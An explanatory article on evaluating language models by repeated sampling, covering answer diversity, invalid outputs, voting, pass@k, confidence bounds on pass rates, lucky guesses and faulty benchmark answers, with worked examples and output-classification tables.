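# Using answer diversity and invalid outputs to tell which problems a language model cannot solve

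## Repeated sampling and the two warning signs

A large language model can give different answers to the same question because the software that runs it usually picks each piece of text partly at random. An evaluator who submits one problem eight times gets eight separate attempts, which may disagree. Researchers compare these attempts to judge whether the model can solve the problem at all. Widely varying final answers and many outputs with no usable answer are warning signs that it can't.

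Take the question of how many positive integers below 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The correct answer is 400. Suppose an evaluator puts it to three models, eight times each, with these invented results:

| Model | Final answers | Most common answer | Distinct answers | Outputs with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 (seven times), 399 | 400, in 7 of 8 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 400, 400, 396, 360, 399, 412, 500, 388 | 400, in 2 of 8 | 7 | 0 |
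| C | 400, 396 | none | 2 | 6 |

Now suppose the evaluator does not know that the answer is 400. The agreement among Model A's answers is encouraging, because there are many ways to get a sum wrong and separate attempts should rarely produce the same mistake. Model B seems to be guessing, or making a different reasoning error each time. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this contrast with a model that has learned the capital of France and answers Paris each time, and one that has not and may answer Naples, then Rome, then Berlin. Model C mostly failed to reach a conclusion, perhaps because the problem is beyond it, or only because the evaluator cut it off too early.

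These readings can fail even on very simple questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, describes asking the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 every time. All ten answers were wrong, even though they varied little and none was missing.

The questions on which a model's help would be most valuable often have no answer key, so an evaluator can't simply mark the outputs. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sought a detector for new questions to which people might not know the answer. They compared it with a detector trained on marked examples, which got worse when those examples came from a different kind of question than the test. Comparing answers with each other requires no marked examples. It also needs only the model's outputs, so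 it works on commercial models whose internals are hidden. However, Kossen and colleagues estimate that it takes five to ten times as much computation as generating a single answer, and studies of hard problems often draw even more samples.

### From probabilities to a final answer

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities. This process is called sampling, and one complete output is a sample.

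The temperature, T, controls how random the sampling is. The software divides the model's raw scores by T before converting them to probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, they have 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token. Repeated outputs should then be identical, though in practice they sometimes differ.

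How much a model's answers vary depends partly on the sampling settings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, found that raising the temperature made answers more diverse and less accurate, and that diversity best separated right answers from wrong ones at an intermediate temperature of 0.5. Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, note that the best settings for a sampling method can change with the task. Studies have no common standard for these settings. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew eight samples per problem at temperature 0.6, while Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 at temperature 0.7, and raw counts of distinct answers from two such studies are not comparable.

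Models usually write out their reasoning on hard problems before giving an answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formally splits each output into a reasoning trace and an extracted answer, and reserves a special symbol for outputs that yield no answer. Only the extracted answer counts when measuring agreement, so two samples that answer 400 agree even if their reasoning differs or one of them reached it by luck.

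Evaluators also cap the number of tokens in an output. An output that reaches the limit is cut off, and it is invalid if it has not given a final answer by then. Otherwise, a program looks for the answer, typically in a prescribed place such as a box at the end, and normalizes it so that 0.5 and 1/2 count as the same. The program can also fail, for instance when a correct answer is in a form it does not recognize.

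Researchers disagree on how to score invalid outputs. Bahuguna drops them before comparing answers, while *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) counts them as wrong when computing accuracy. In that paper, the program found no answer in up to 17.4% of outputs on one mathematics benchmark, enough for the two rules to rank some of the competing methods differently. On one problem, Model C was right in one of eight outputs, but only two of the eight were valid, so its accuracy is 1/8 if invalid outputs count as wrong and 1/2 if they are dropped.

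### Voting, pass rate and coverage

The usual way to turn many samples into one answer is majority voting, also known as self-consistency. It returns the most common answer, even if fewer than half the samples give it. The majority share is the fraction of samples that give this answer. It is 7/8 for model A and 2/8 for model B, whose most common answer happens to be correct.

Voting helps only when the correct answer is the model's most common one. When a wrong answer is most common, extra samples make voting more likely to choose it. Bahuguna measured this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on 198 hard science questions. Voting over 64 samples raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%, but it lowered the chance of a correct result on 56.6% of the questions. The average rose because large gains on a minority of questions outweighed mostly smaller losses on the majority.

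The pass rate of a problem is the probability that a single sample is correct. Evaluators estimate it by the share of correct samples, here with invalid ones counted as wrong: 87.5% for model A, 25% for model B and 12.5% for model C. Coverage, or pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. An evaluator who has drawn n samples, of which c are correct, can estimate it with a standard formula, which *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) restates:

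pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n, so the fraction is the chance of choosing only failures. For model B, with n = 8, c = 2 and k = 4, 15 of the 70 possible choices contain no correct answer. Coverage is therefore 1 − 15/70, or 79%, which means that a model that is wrong three times out of four will probably produce the right answer at least once in four attempts.

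Averaged over a benchmark, coverage is the expected fraction of problems that at least one sample solves, and it can rise substantially with more samples. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested a model on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues. The model fixed 15.9% of the issues with one sample and 56% with 250. On 441 hard geometry problems in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), the average sample was correct 24% of the time, but coverage was 60% at eight samples and 69% at sixteen. An evaluator who stopped at eight and called the remaining problems unsolvable would have been wrong about a good number of them, because the next eight samples solved them.

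Coverage can mislead in two ways. It is useful only if someone can recognize the correct answer among the samples, and in the geometry study, the method for picking one of the sixteen answers was right on only 38% of problems. Guessing also raises coverage when there are few possible answers. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* notes that with four options, ten blind guesses include the correct one 94% of the time.

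### Scoring a warning sign

Researchers use problems with known answers to test whether scatter predicts failure. The most common score is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure shows more scatter than a randomly chosen success.

Suppose a model fails three problems, giving 7, 5 and 3 distinct answers, and solves two, giving 4 and 1. There are six ways to pair a failure with a success. The failure has more distinct answers in five of them, all except 3 against 4, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A tie would count as half. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. A score reliably below 0.5 means the signal tends to be higher on the problems the model solves.

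Kuhn and colleagues ran nearly this test, sampling ten answers per question from OPT, an openly available model. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, the ten answers had an average of 3.9 distinct meanings when the model was wrong and 1.9 when it was right, and the count alone had an AUROC of 0.79. On CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied passage, the averages were 1.8 and 1.3, and the AUROC was only 0.66. AUROC measures how well the count ranks wrong answers above right ones, so an evaluator still has to choose a cutoff for how many distinct answers are too many.

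AUROC also needs a yes-or-no outcome, but pass rates come in degrees, so the evaluator can use rank correlation instead. This ranks the problems once by the signal and once by the pass rate, then compares the two orders. A value of +1 means the orders are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they have no consistent relation. Suppose four problems have 1, 3, 4 and 7 distinct answers and pass rates of 90%, 40%, 50% and 0%. Problems with more distinct answers mostly have lower pass rates, but the middle two are out of order. Spearman's formula, the usual version of rank correlation, gives −0.8. A working signal should give a negative value here, since the number of distinct answers should rise as the pass rate falls.

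### Three benchmarks and their formats

Three benchmarks recur in this research. MATH-500 has 500 mathematics problems with free-form answers. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a school competition in which every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with four options.

The answer format limits how much a model's answers can vary. In eight samples, a model that is only guessing can give eight different answers to an AIME problem but at most four to a GPQA-Diamond question, where two random guesses will agree a quarter of the time.

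Multiple choice also limits the AUROC, because lucky guesses look the same as unlucky ones. Althoubi estimated this ceiling by assuming that a model either solves a question or guesses evenly among the options. Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight Google model, was right on 38.6% of the GPQA-Diamond answers that the grader could read. Chance is 25%, so under this assumption about 18% of the answers came from solving the question, and more than half of the correct ones were lucky guesses. This would limit any signal computed from the model's outputs to an AUROC of at most 0.735. Agreement between samples reached 0.605, which is weak, but less so when compared with this ceiling than with a perfect score of 1.

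Invalid outputs also depend on the benchmark. In Althoubi's data, Qwen3-8B with reasoning mode on wrote about 5,300 tokens per problem on MATH-500 and 16,000 on AIME. The 32,768-token limit cut off 0.6% of its MATH-500 outputs and 9.2% of its AIME outputs. Gemma-3-12B almost never hit the limit on GPQA-Diamond, but the grader could not match 7% of its outputs there to any option because the model had returned a computed value instead of a letter. The cut-off outputs may be related to difficulty, but the unmatched answers look like a formatting problem.

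### Where the idea came from

Treating varied answers as a sign of ignorance grew out of work on hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods fluently. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) hypothesized that hallucinated answers are diverse. They sampled 200 answers per question and computed the entropy of the answer distribution, which is low when a model keeps giving the same answer and high when its answers vary widely. On TriviaQA, entropy was lower on average for the questions the model got right.

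Entropy worked less well on programming tasks. Larger models solved more of them but often wrote many different correct programs, so entropy could be high even when they succeeded. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that entropy was "not a robust measure" of whether a model knows an answer, partly because they computed it over exact sequences of tokens, which meant that the same answer in different words counted as a different answer.

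Kuhn and colleagues addressed the wording problem with semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before measuring their spread. Two answers belong together if, given the question, each implies the other, and a smaller language model checks whether they do. In their example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Merging the two versions of Paris lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33.

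Farquhar and colleagues then tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks, where it averaged an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. They aimed to detect "confabulations", wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, and stated that the method does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

The pattern also holds in mathematics, where a program can compare final answers directly, without a model to judge their meaning. *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* (2026) reports an experiment with 40 samples for each of 7,500 training problems from MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 is drawn. All of the small models tested gave more distinct answers to problems they got wrong than to problems they got right. The number of distinct answers also rose with the problem's difficulty grade, so some of the diversity may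 reflect how hard a problem is in general rather than whether a particular model can solve it.

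## Deciding what counts as a problem the model cannot solve

To test whether scattered answers predict failure, a researcher first needs a set of problems that the model cannot solve. The obvious way to get one is to take every problem on which all the samples scored zero. But a zero can have at least five causes, and each calls for a different response:

| Why every sample scored zero | What the evaluator should do |
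|---|---|
| The pass rate is effectively nil | Stop sampling and try a stronger model |
| The pass rate is low but above zero | Draw more samples, if something can recognize a correct one |
| The token limit is too small | Raise the limit and run the problem again |
| The reference answer is wrong | Correct it and rescore the existing samples |
| The problem has no answer, or several | Repair the problem or remove it |

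Only the first cause justifies calling a problem unsolvable for the model. The last two are faults in the benchmark, which sampling cannot reveal.

### How much a run of failures proves

If the pass rate on a problem is p and the samples are independent, the chance that all n samples fail is (1 − p)^n. At a pass rate of 5%, eight samples all fail 66% of the time, so most such problems look unsolvable in that test.

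An evaluator who has seen n failures and no success can ask how high the pass rate could be before such a run became implausible. The usual cutoff for "implausible" is a chance below 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the pass rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Samples, all wrong | Upper bound on the pass rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 32 | 8.9% |
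| 64 | 4.6% |
| 256 | 1.2% |

If a model fails all n samples, the 95% upper bound on its solve rate is approximately 3/n when n is more than about 30. Eight failures in a row are compatible with a model that solves the problem almost one time in three, and it takes 299 to bring the bound below 1%.

The formula assumes that the pass rate stays the same from one sample to the next. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, checked this with a small Llama model on MATH-500. They compared five sessions of 256 samples per problem and found that pass rates varied between sessions barely more than they would by chance.

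The bound applies to one problem at a time, but evaluators usually search a whole benchmark and select the problems with no correct samples. Of 100 problems with a pass rate of 35%, about three will have no correct answers in eight samples by chance. All three will be labeled "unsolvable" and given an upper bound of 31%, which is below their true pass rate.

### Problems first solved after many attempts

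Models often solve a problem only after repeated failures. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports results from 32 attempts per task on TBLITE, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a terminal. The small model Tmax-9B completed 55% of the tasks in an average single attempt, but 84% at least once. Nearly two thirds of its failures in an average single attempt were therefore on tasks it could do. The stronger GLM-5.2 completed 73% in an average single attempt and 92% at least once.

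*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why coverage of a benchmark keeps rising slowly in this way. On a problem with pass rate p, each further sample multiplies the chance of continued failure by 1 − p, so the model succeeds quickly unless p is tiny. It has an even chance of solving a problem with a pass rate of 10% within seven samples, but needs 693 samples for the same chance when the pass rate is 0.1%. Benchmarks contain many problems with pass rates this low. They make up most of what remains once the model has solved the easier ones, and it solves them one by one over hundreds or thousands of samples.

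In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), the research organization Epoch AI looked for the point at which more attempts stop solving new problems. It ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, 32 times. The model solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% in at least one of the 32, but going from 16 runs to 32 added only 1.5 percentage points. Epoch then picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and ran GPT-5 on each another 100 times, but it solved none of them.

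This is good evidence that GPT-5 would not have solved many more problems with another hundred tries, but as Epoch AI pointed out, it can't establish a pass rate of zero. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. Its pass rate is then 1 in 1,024, and it needs about 709 samples for an even chance of success. If all ten problems had been like this, there would still have been a 38% chance that none of the 1,000 extra samples was correct.

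Drawing more samples makes lower pass rates detectable, but some will still be too low to detect. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), which forecasts coverage at 10,000 samples, could not estimate pass rates below about 1 in 10,000. Its procedure for allocating a fixed number of samples is still useful here. The next sample always goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the one with the fewest attempts. This concentrates sampling on problems the model has not yet solved.

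No test can show that a pass rate is exactly zero, so "effectively nil" must mean "below some rate that matters". An evaluator who would never pay for more than 100 samples can reasonably treat a pass rate of 0.1% as nil, but someone with an automatic checker and a famous open problem might not, because they may be willing to draw many more samples.

### Too small a budget

A model may also fail a problem because it runs out of tokens. Epoch first limited GPT-5 to 100,000 tokens per problem on FrontierMath, and the model exceeded the limit on 3% of problems and scored 25%. With a limit ten times higher, it never ran out and scored 29%. The lower limit can explain at most three points of that four-point difference, and the rest is probably variation between runs.

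The budget matters more on harder problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave models 68 open conjectures posed or popularized by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Solving one meant proving or disproving it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The official test allowed one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and four other models resolved none.

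Adamczewski and Bloom also made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with a larger budget. These resolved three more conjectures, bringing the total to five, and each resolution of these three cost more than $300. The model resolved two of the three in only one of three attempts, so those two had a low pass rate and also needed a large budget. Another 56 conjectures remained unresolved after 172 completed attempts. This is not conclusive, because none of them had more than five attempts, and five failures leave an upper bound of 45% on the pass rate.

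### Problems solved by guessing

The opposite error is to credit a model with solving a problem when it only guessed the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, where each question has four options, eight uniform guesses include the correct one 90% of the time (1 − 0.75^8). Lucky guesses are rarer on AIME when there are few samples, because eight random guesses among its 1,000 possible answers include the right one less than 1% of the time. With 1,024 guesses, the chance rises to 64%.

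Models also guess better than uniformly, because some answers are more common than others. Brown and colleagues found that Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solves 0.27% of MATH problems in a single attempt but produces at least one correct answer for 57% of them in 10,000 attempts. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) suspected in *Keep Guessing?* that this did not reflect hidden mathematical ability. They built a baseline that submits the k most frequent answers in the benchmark's training set, without using the problem text. On 128 MATH problems, this baseline beat every Pythia model.

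The list also did surprisingly well against a stronger model. At 1,000 attempts, Llama-3-70B had a coverage of 97%, and the list alone had 73%. Ten samples from the model followed by 990 entries from the list gave 91%, so the list provided most of the value of the model's other 990 samples. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models, since they often repeat answers and the list never does. Yona and colleagues suggest reporting a model's gain over guessing as a share of the largest possible gain, which for Llama-3-70B is (97 − 73)/(100 − 73), or 89%.

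They also read ten solutions in which Pythia-12B, the largest of these models, reached the correct answer, and found faulty reasoning in nine. In one of those nine, the model derived 10 = 4x, concluded that x = 5, and was marked right because the correct answer was 5.

Checking the reasoning as well as the answer would catch such cases, and it can change a study's conclusion. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained further on mathematics. With enough samples, the original model caught up with the trained one on ordinary coverage, which checks only the answer. They then counted an answer as a success only if another model also judged its reasoning correct. On the AIME papers of 2024 and 2025, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of samples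 up to 1,024, so part of the original model's coverage had evidently come from lucky answers.

Stronger models also make reasoning errors in solutions with correct answers. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected solutions by three leading models to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions in many subjects. Of 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 contained a reasoning error. These were not necessarily all lucky guesses, because Yeadon and colleagues marked the first false step whether or not it affected the result. A rule that rejects every flawed solution would therefore be too strict for deciding what a model can solve.

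Such checks also take a lot of work and are unreliable. Yeadon and colleagues had physicists and a pair of debating AI models review the solutions separately, and in about a fifth of cases the two reviews disagreed about whether the solution contained an error. A sensible compromise is to check the reasoning only on problems with one or two correct answers among many samples, where the check could change the verdict.

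### Correct answers that lose the vote

Some problems count as solvable when measured by coverage but not when measured by majority voting. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. There is a 94% chance that at least one of eight samples is correct. As the number of samples grows, coverage approaches 100% while the accuracy of the majority vote approaches zero.

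Bay and Yearick call the difference between coverage and voting accuracy the identifiability gap, and measured it on existing collections of samples. With 256 samples per problem from Llama-3.2-1B on MATH-500, coverage was 88%, while voting accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Llama-3-8B produced the correct answer to every problem at least once in 10,000 samples, but voting was right on only 87%. Some of this coverage is presumably luck of the kind that Yona and colleagues found, especially for a model as small as Llama-3.2-1B, so the gap overstates how many problems the model truly solves but voting gets wrong.

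The same data make scattered answers a less reliable sign that a model cannot solve a problem. Llama-3.2-1B had a pass rate above one half on only 20% of the MATH-500 problems, yet voting got 45% right. So on more than half of the problems that voting got right, the model was wrong at least half the time, but its wrong answers were so spread out that the correct one still got the most votes. If a model is right 30% of the time and never repeats a mistake, the correct answer wins the vote easily, even though the model's answers are very diverse.

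If a model produces a correct sample but the vote among its samples picks a wrong answer, the problem counts as solvable when a test suite or proof checker can identify the correct sample, but not when the user has only the vote. An evaluator should put these problems in a separate group or state which definition of solvable the test uses.

### Wrong reference answers

Benchmarks of hard problems contain many wrong reference answers, because few people can check them. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers.

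FrontierMath also had errors that took a long time to come to light. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of the problems had errors, and in October 2025 it allowed for 10%. In May 2026, it announced on its page for *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch had addressed errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

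Errors like these are concentrated among the problems on which a model scores zero. If ten of 100 problems have wrong reference answers and a model solves 60 of the other 90, it scores zero on 40 problems. A quarter of those 40 have wrong reference answers, compared with 10% of the full set. This share rises as models improve. A model that solved 85 of the 90 sound problems would score zero on 15, and two thirds of those would have wrong reference answers.

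Grading errors also distort tests of whether answer diversity is a useful warning sign. A strong model may give the same correct answer in all eight samples and score zero on each. This looks like a consistent error, which makes agreement seem a less reliable sign of correctness than it is.

Because the errors are concentrated, reviewers know where to look. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, researchers checked the original exam for every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. They found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam with 25 such questions. The other low-scoring questions were difficult, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the models had not seen.

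A program that checks answers can be wrong too. Epoch also maintains *Open Problems*, a collection of unsolved mathematics problems, each with its own program for checking solutions. In July 2026 it withdrew two of the problems because their programs could have missed correct solutions.

### Problems with no answer

Some questions have no correct answer. *HLE-Verified* (2026), an effort to clean up Humanity's Last Exam, lists several ways a question can be flawed: it may contradict itself, leave out a necessary condition, or rest on a theory that later results have overturned. Other questions have more than one defensible answer. Yeadon and colleagues describe a question on metal fatigue that cannot be answered without a maximum number of load cycles, which it does not give. The reference answer assumes ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice.

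It may be unknown whether an open problem has an answer. A program can confirm that a mathematical object has the desired properties, but it can't confirm that no such object exists. For this reason, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that at least 10% and probably less than 40% of its open problems have no solution that a model could submit. Adamczewski and Bloom largely avoided this difficulty by accepting a disproof as well as a proof, though a conjecture could still be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms.

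Models often don't point out such faults themselves. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a test called UnsolvableQA, which mixes solvable problems with impossible ones. To make the impossible mathematics problems, they had a model solve an AIME problem, plan a contradiction, and rewrite the problem to include it. For the impossible puzzles, such as mazes with every route blocked, a program confirmed that no solution existed.

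Gemini 3 recognized more than 90% of the impossible puzzles in most categories. On the AIME problems, it answered 95% of the sound ones correctly but recognized only 21% of the contradictory ones. GPT-5.1, at a low reasoning setting, did best on the contradictory ones, recognizing 43%. A model can easily verify that a maze is blocked by trying every route, but it may notice a contradiction in a competition problem only if it checks a condition it did not need for its answer.

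Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SOOHAK*, instead used problems whose flaws occurred naturally. While assembling a benchmark of research-level mathematics, they rejected some submissions for contradictions, missing assumptions or the lack of a unique answer, and they turned 99 of these into a test. A model passed only if it diagnosed the flaw. The best of eleven models, GLM-5, did so 49% of the time, and Qwen3-235B less than 3%. GLM-5 solved under 10% of the benchmark's hardest sound problems, which placed it among the weaker models on that set, so the ability to notice flawed problems does not simply come with problem-solving ability.

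These models are no longer the newest, and part of the failure comes from how people word the prompt. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) tested seven open models on 313 sound problems and 1,102 versions with missing or contradictory information. When the prompt mentioned that a problem might be unsolvable, the models declined to answer the faulty ones much more often and still rarely rejected sound ones. An evaluator can therefore rerun every problem the model never solved with such a hint, which takes little effort and may expose a faulty problem. If the model doesn't object, that is only weak evidence that the problem is sound.

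### What to record

A score of zero depends on the model and its settings, the date, the number of samples, the token limit, and the method of checking answers, so the label should include all of these. For the ten FrontierMath problems that Epoch sampled again, the label would be: "GPT-5, medium reasoning effort, October 2025; 0 correct in 132 samples; limit of 1,000,000 tokens; original FrontierMath answers." A reader can then calculate an upper bound on each pass rate of about 2.2%, and see that the label predates the correction of the answers and needs rechecking.

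The date matters because these labels quickly become outdated. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that all the models it had tried would together solve less than 70% of FrontierMath's first three tiers, even with repeated runs. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on the corrected version, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Better models and better reference answers both contributed to the increase. All 68 conjectures in the Erdős benchmark were open in August 2026, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page (2026) listed 17 as solved by October 29.

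One of them is Erdős problem 1, which dates from 1931 and asks how tightly one can pack a set of whole numbers if no two of its subsets may have the same sum. In the official test, no model resolved it within the $300 limit. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture during that test, but its run cost $405, exceeding the limit because Epoch had metered it at another model's lower prices. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore left the result out of the benchmark score. It is still accurate to record that GPT-6 Astra produced no accepted proof in one attempt with a $300 limit, but it would have been false to call the problem unsolvable for that model.

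## Drawing samples, sorting outputs and computing the two measures

Answer diversity and the invalid share are easy to compute, but both depend on choices the evaluator makes beforehand. In five steps, the evaluator fixes the settings, draws the samples and logs how each one ended, extracts the answers, sorts the outputs, and computes the measures.

Suppose an evaluator draws 16 samples for a counting problem. Five answer 42, three answer 36, two answer 40 and one answers 7. The other five are invalid: three reached the token limit, one stopped without reaching a conclusion, and one contains an answer that the program can't read. The entropy of the answers is 1.79 bits if the evaluator excludes the invalid outputs, 2.13 bits if they count together as one answer, and 2.85 bits if each counts as a separate answer.

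### Fixing the settings

The prompt must be the same for every sample and should tell the model where to put its final answer, usually in a box at the end. Bahuguna compared cryptographic fingerprints of the prompt template to check that it was identical in every run. Many prompts include an example answer. *QuickScope* (Lundy, Raman and Leyton-Brown, 2026) presents a tool that searches for the kinds of question a model reliably gets wrong, and its prompt for numerical questions uses a boxed 42 as the example. A model that can't solve the problem might copy the example, so it is safer to show a value that couldn't be a real answer. Each sample needs a new conversation, or the earlier answers become part of the prompt. The evaluator should turn off any cache that returns stored responses to repeated prompts.

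The sampling settings should be the same for every problem. Besides the temperature, many studies set top-p, which limits each draw to the most likely tokens that together hold a given share of the probability. Althoubi used a top-p of 0.95, which excludes at most the least likely 5% of the probability. Lundy and colleagues left the temperature at the provider's default. The temperature of some hosted models can't be changed, and the evaluator should then record the model version and the date, since the provider may change the default.

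A short trial run shows whether the token limit is high enough. Bahuguna tried Qwen3.5-9B, a model that reasons at length before answering, on a handful of GPQA-Diamond questions. With limits of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, every output reached the limit without giving an answer. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, 59% of outputs gave one. At the lower limits, the invalid share would have been 100% on every question tried, whether or not the model could answer it.

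Every problem should get the same number of samples, because more samples produce more distinct answers. Eight or sixteen samples are enough to reveal heavy disagreement, but too few to measure entropy accurately.

### Logging and extracting

For each sample, the evaluator should save the full text, the number of tokens and the finish reason. The finish reason is a field, returned by most model-serving software, that records whether the model ended the output itself or the software cut it off at the token limit. Without it, a cutoff that happens to fall after a complete sentence is hard to recognize. Althoubi saved the finish reason and the grading rule that produced the verdict for all 74,944 outputs in the study, so other researchers can separate the causes of missing answers without running the models again.

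A parser, the program that finds the final answer, usually tries several rules in order. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 53 models on simple arithmetic. Its parser looks first for a boxed answer, then for phrases such as "the answer is", then for results printed in code blocks, and finally for numbers in the last lines. If an output has several boxes, this parser and the one used by Lundy and colleagues both take the last, which is sensible because models sometimes box intermediate results too.

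The parser then normalizes the answers it has extracted. In the example, the five outputs that answer 42 might contain "42" three times, "42.0" once and "forty-two" once. Without normalization, these would count as three different answers, and the entropy would rise from 1.79 to 2.41 bits even though the five outputs give the same answer. If the evaluator shuffles the options of a multiple-choice question between samples, the parser must also translate each letter back into the option it stood for.

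A parser may check the form of an answer, for instance that it is a whole number, but it should not check whether the answer is right. Some of Srivastava and colleagues' rules do check this. Their parser accepts a sorted list only if it contains the original numbers in the correct order, and a quotient only if it is close to the true result. When a wrong answer fails one of these checks, the parser tries its next rule, and if every rule fails, the output counts as unparseable. The study excludes unparseable outputs from its accuracy figures, so these rules can make a model look more accurate than it is. They would also make its answers look less diverse, because the discarded answers are all wrong.

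They also reject any sum that equals one of the numbers in the list, to avoid mistaking a copied input for an answer. This will occasionally discard a correct answer, such as 5 for the list 5, 3 and −3.

### Sorting the outputs

Each output then goes into one of seven classes:

| Class | How to recognize it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The parser finds a final answer in an acceptable form | Use it to measure diversity |
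| Truncated | The output reached the limit before giving a final answer | Count it as invalid |
| Finished without an answer | The model ended the output itself but gave no final answer | Count it as invalid |
| Unparseable | A final answer is there, but the parser can't read it | Improve the parser; count it as invalid if that fails |
| Outside the offered options | The answer matches none of the choices | Count it as invalid |
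| "I don't know" or a refusal | The model declines to answer | Count it as invalid, but list it separately |
| Service error | A network or server failure prevented a complete output | Draw a replacement and leave the error out of all totals |

The finish reason alone doesn't show whether an output is invalid, because the model may give its answer and then reach the limit while checking it. In Althoubi's data, 66 of Qwen3-8B's 720 AIME outputs with reasoning mode on reached the limit, but only 56 outputs had no answer. The parser must therefore have found an answer in at least ten of the cut-off outputs. These may have been final answers or numbers from unfinished working. A cautious evaluator accepts an answer from a cut-off output only if it is in the prescribed box, and reads a few such outputs to check that the answers are final.

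If a timeout comes from a failed connection, the lost output can be replaced without harm, because the failure carries no information about the model. But some timeouts happen because the evaluator's program has a fixed time limit, which was two minutes in Lundy and colleagues' tests. If the model was still writing when time ran out, the limit acted as a token limit, and the output belongs with the truncated ones. Replacing it would bias the data toward short outputs by removing long attempts.

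"I don't know" needs its own count. It is a response to the problem, so it isn't a formatting failure, but if it were treated as an ordinary answer, 16 "I don't know" responses would count as perfect agreement.

Answers outside the offered options can badly distort diversity. On a test with four options, one model appeared to give 20 distinct answers before Althoubi removed the invalid ones, and four afterwards. The distortion is worst for models that often ignore the required format, so it doesn't cancel out when an evaluator compares two models. If a model returns a value that matches exactly one option, the parser can convert it to that option's letter and count it as valid. An AIME answer of 1,204 should also count as valid. It can't be right, because AIME answers stop at 999, but it is still an answer that differs from the others.

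### Four measures of diversity

Let pᵢ be the share of valid answers that give answer i. The example has 11 valid answers, so the shares are 5/11, 3/11, 2/11 and 1/11.

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct answers | Count of answers with pᵢ > 0 | 4 |
| Majority share | Largest pᵢ | 5/11, or 45% |
| Answer entropy | −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ | 1.79 bits |
| Effective number of answers | 1 / Σ pᵢ² | 121/39, or 3.10 |

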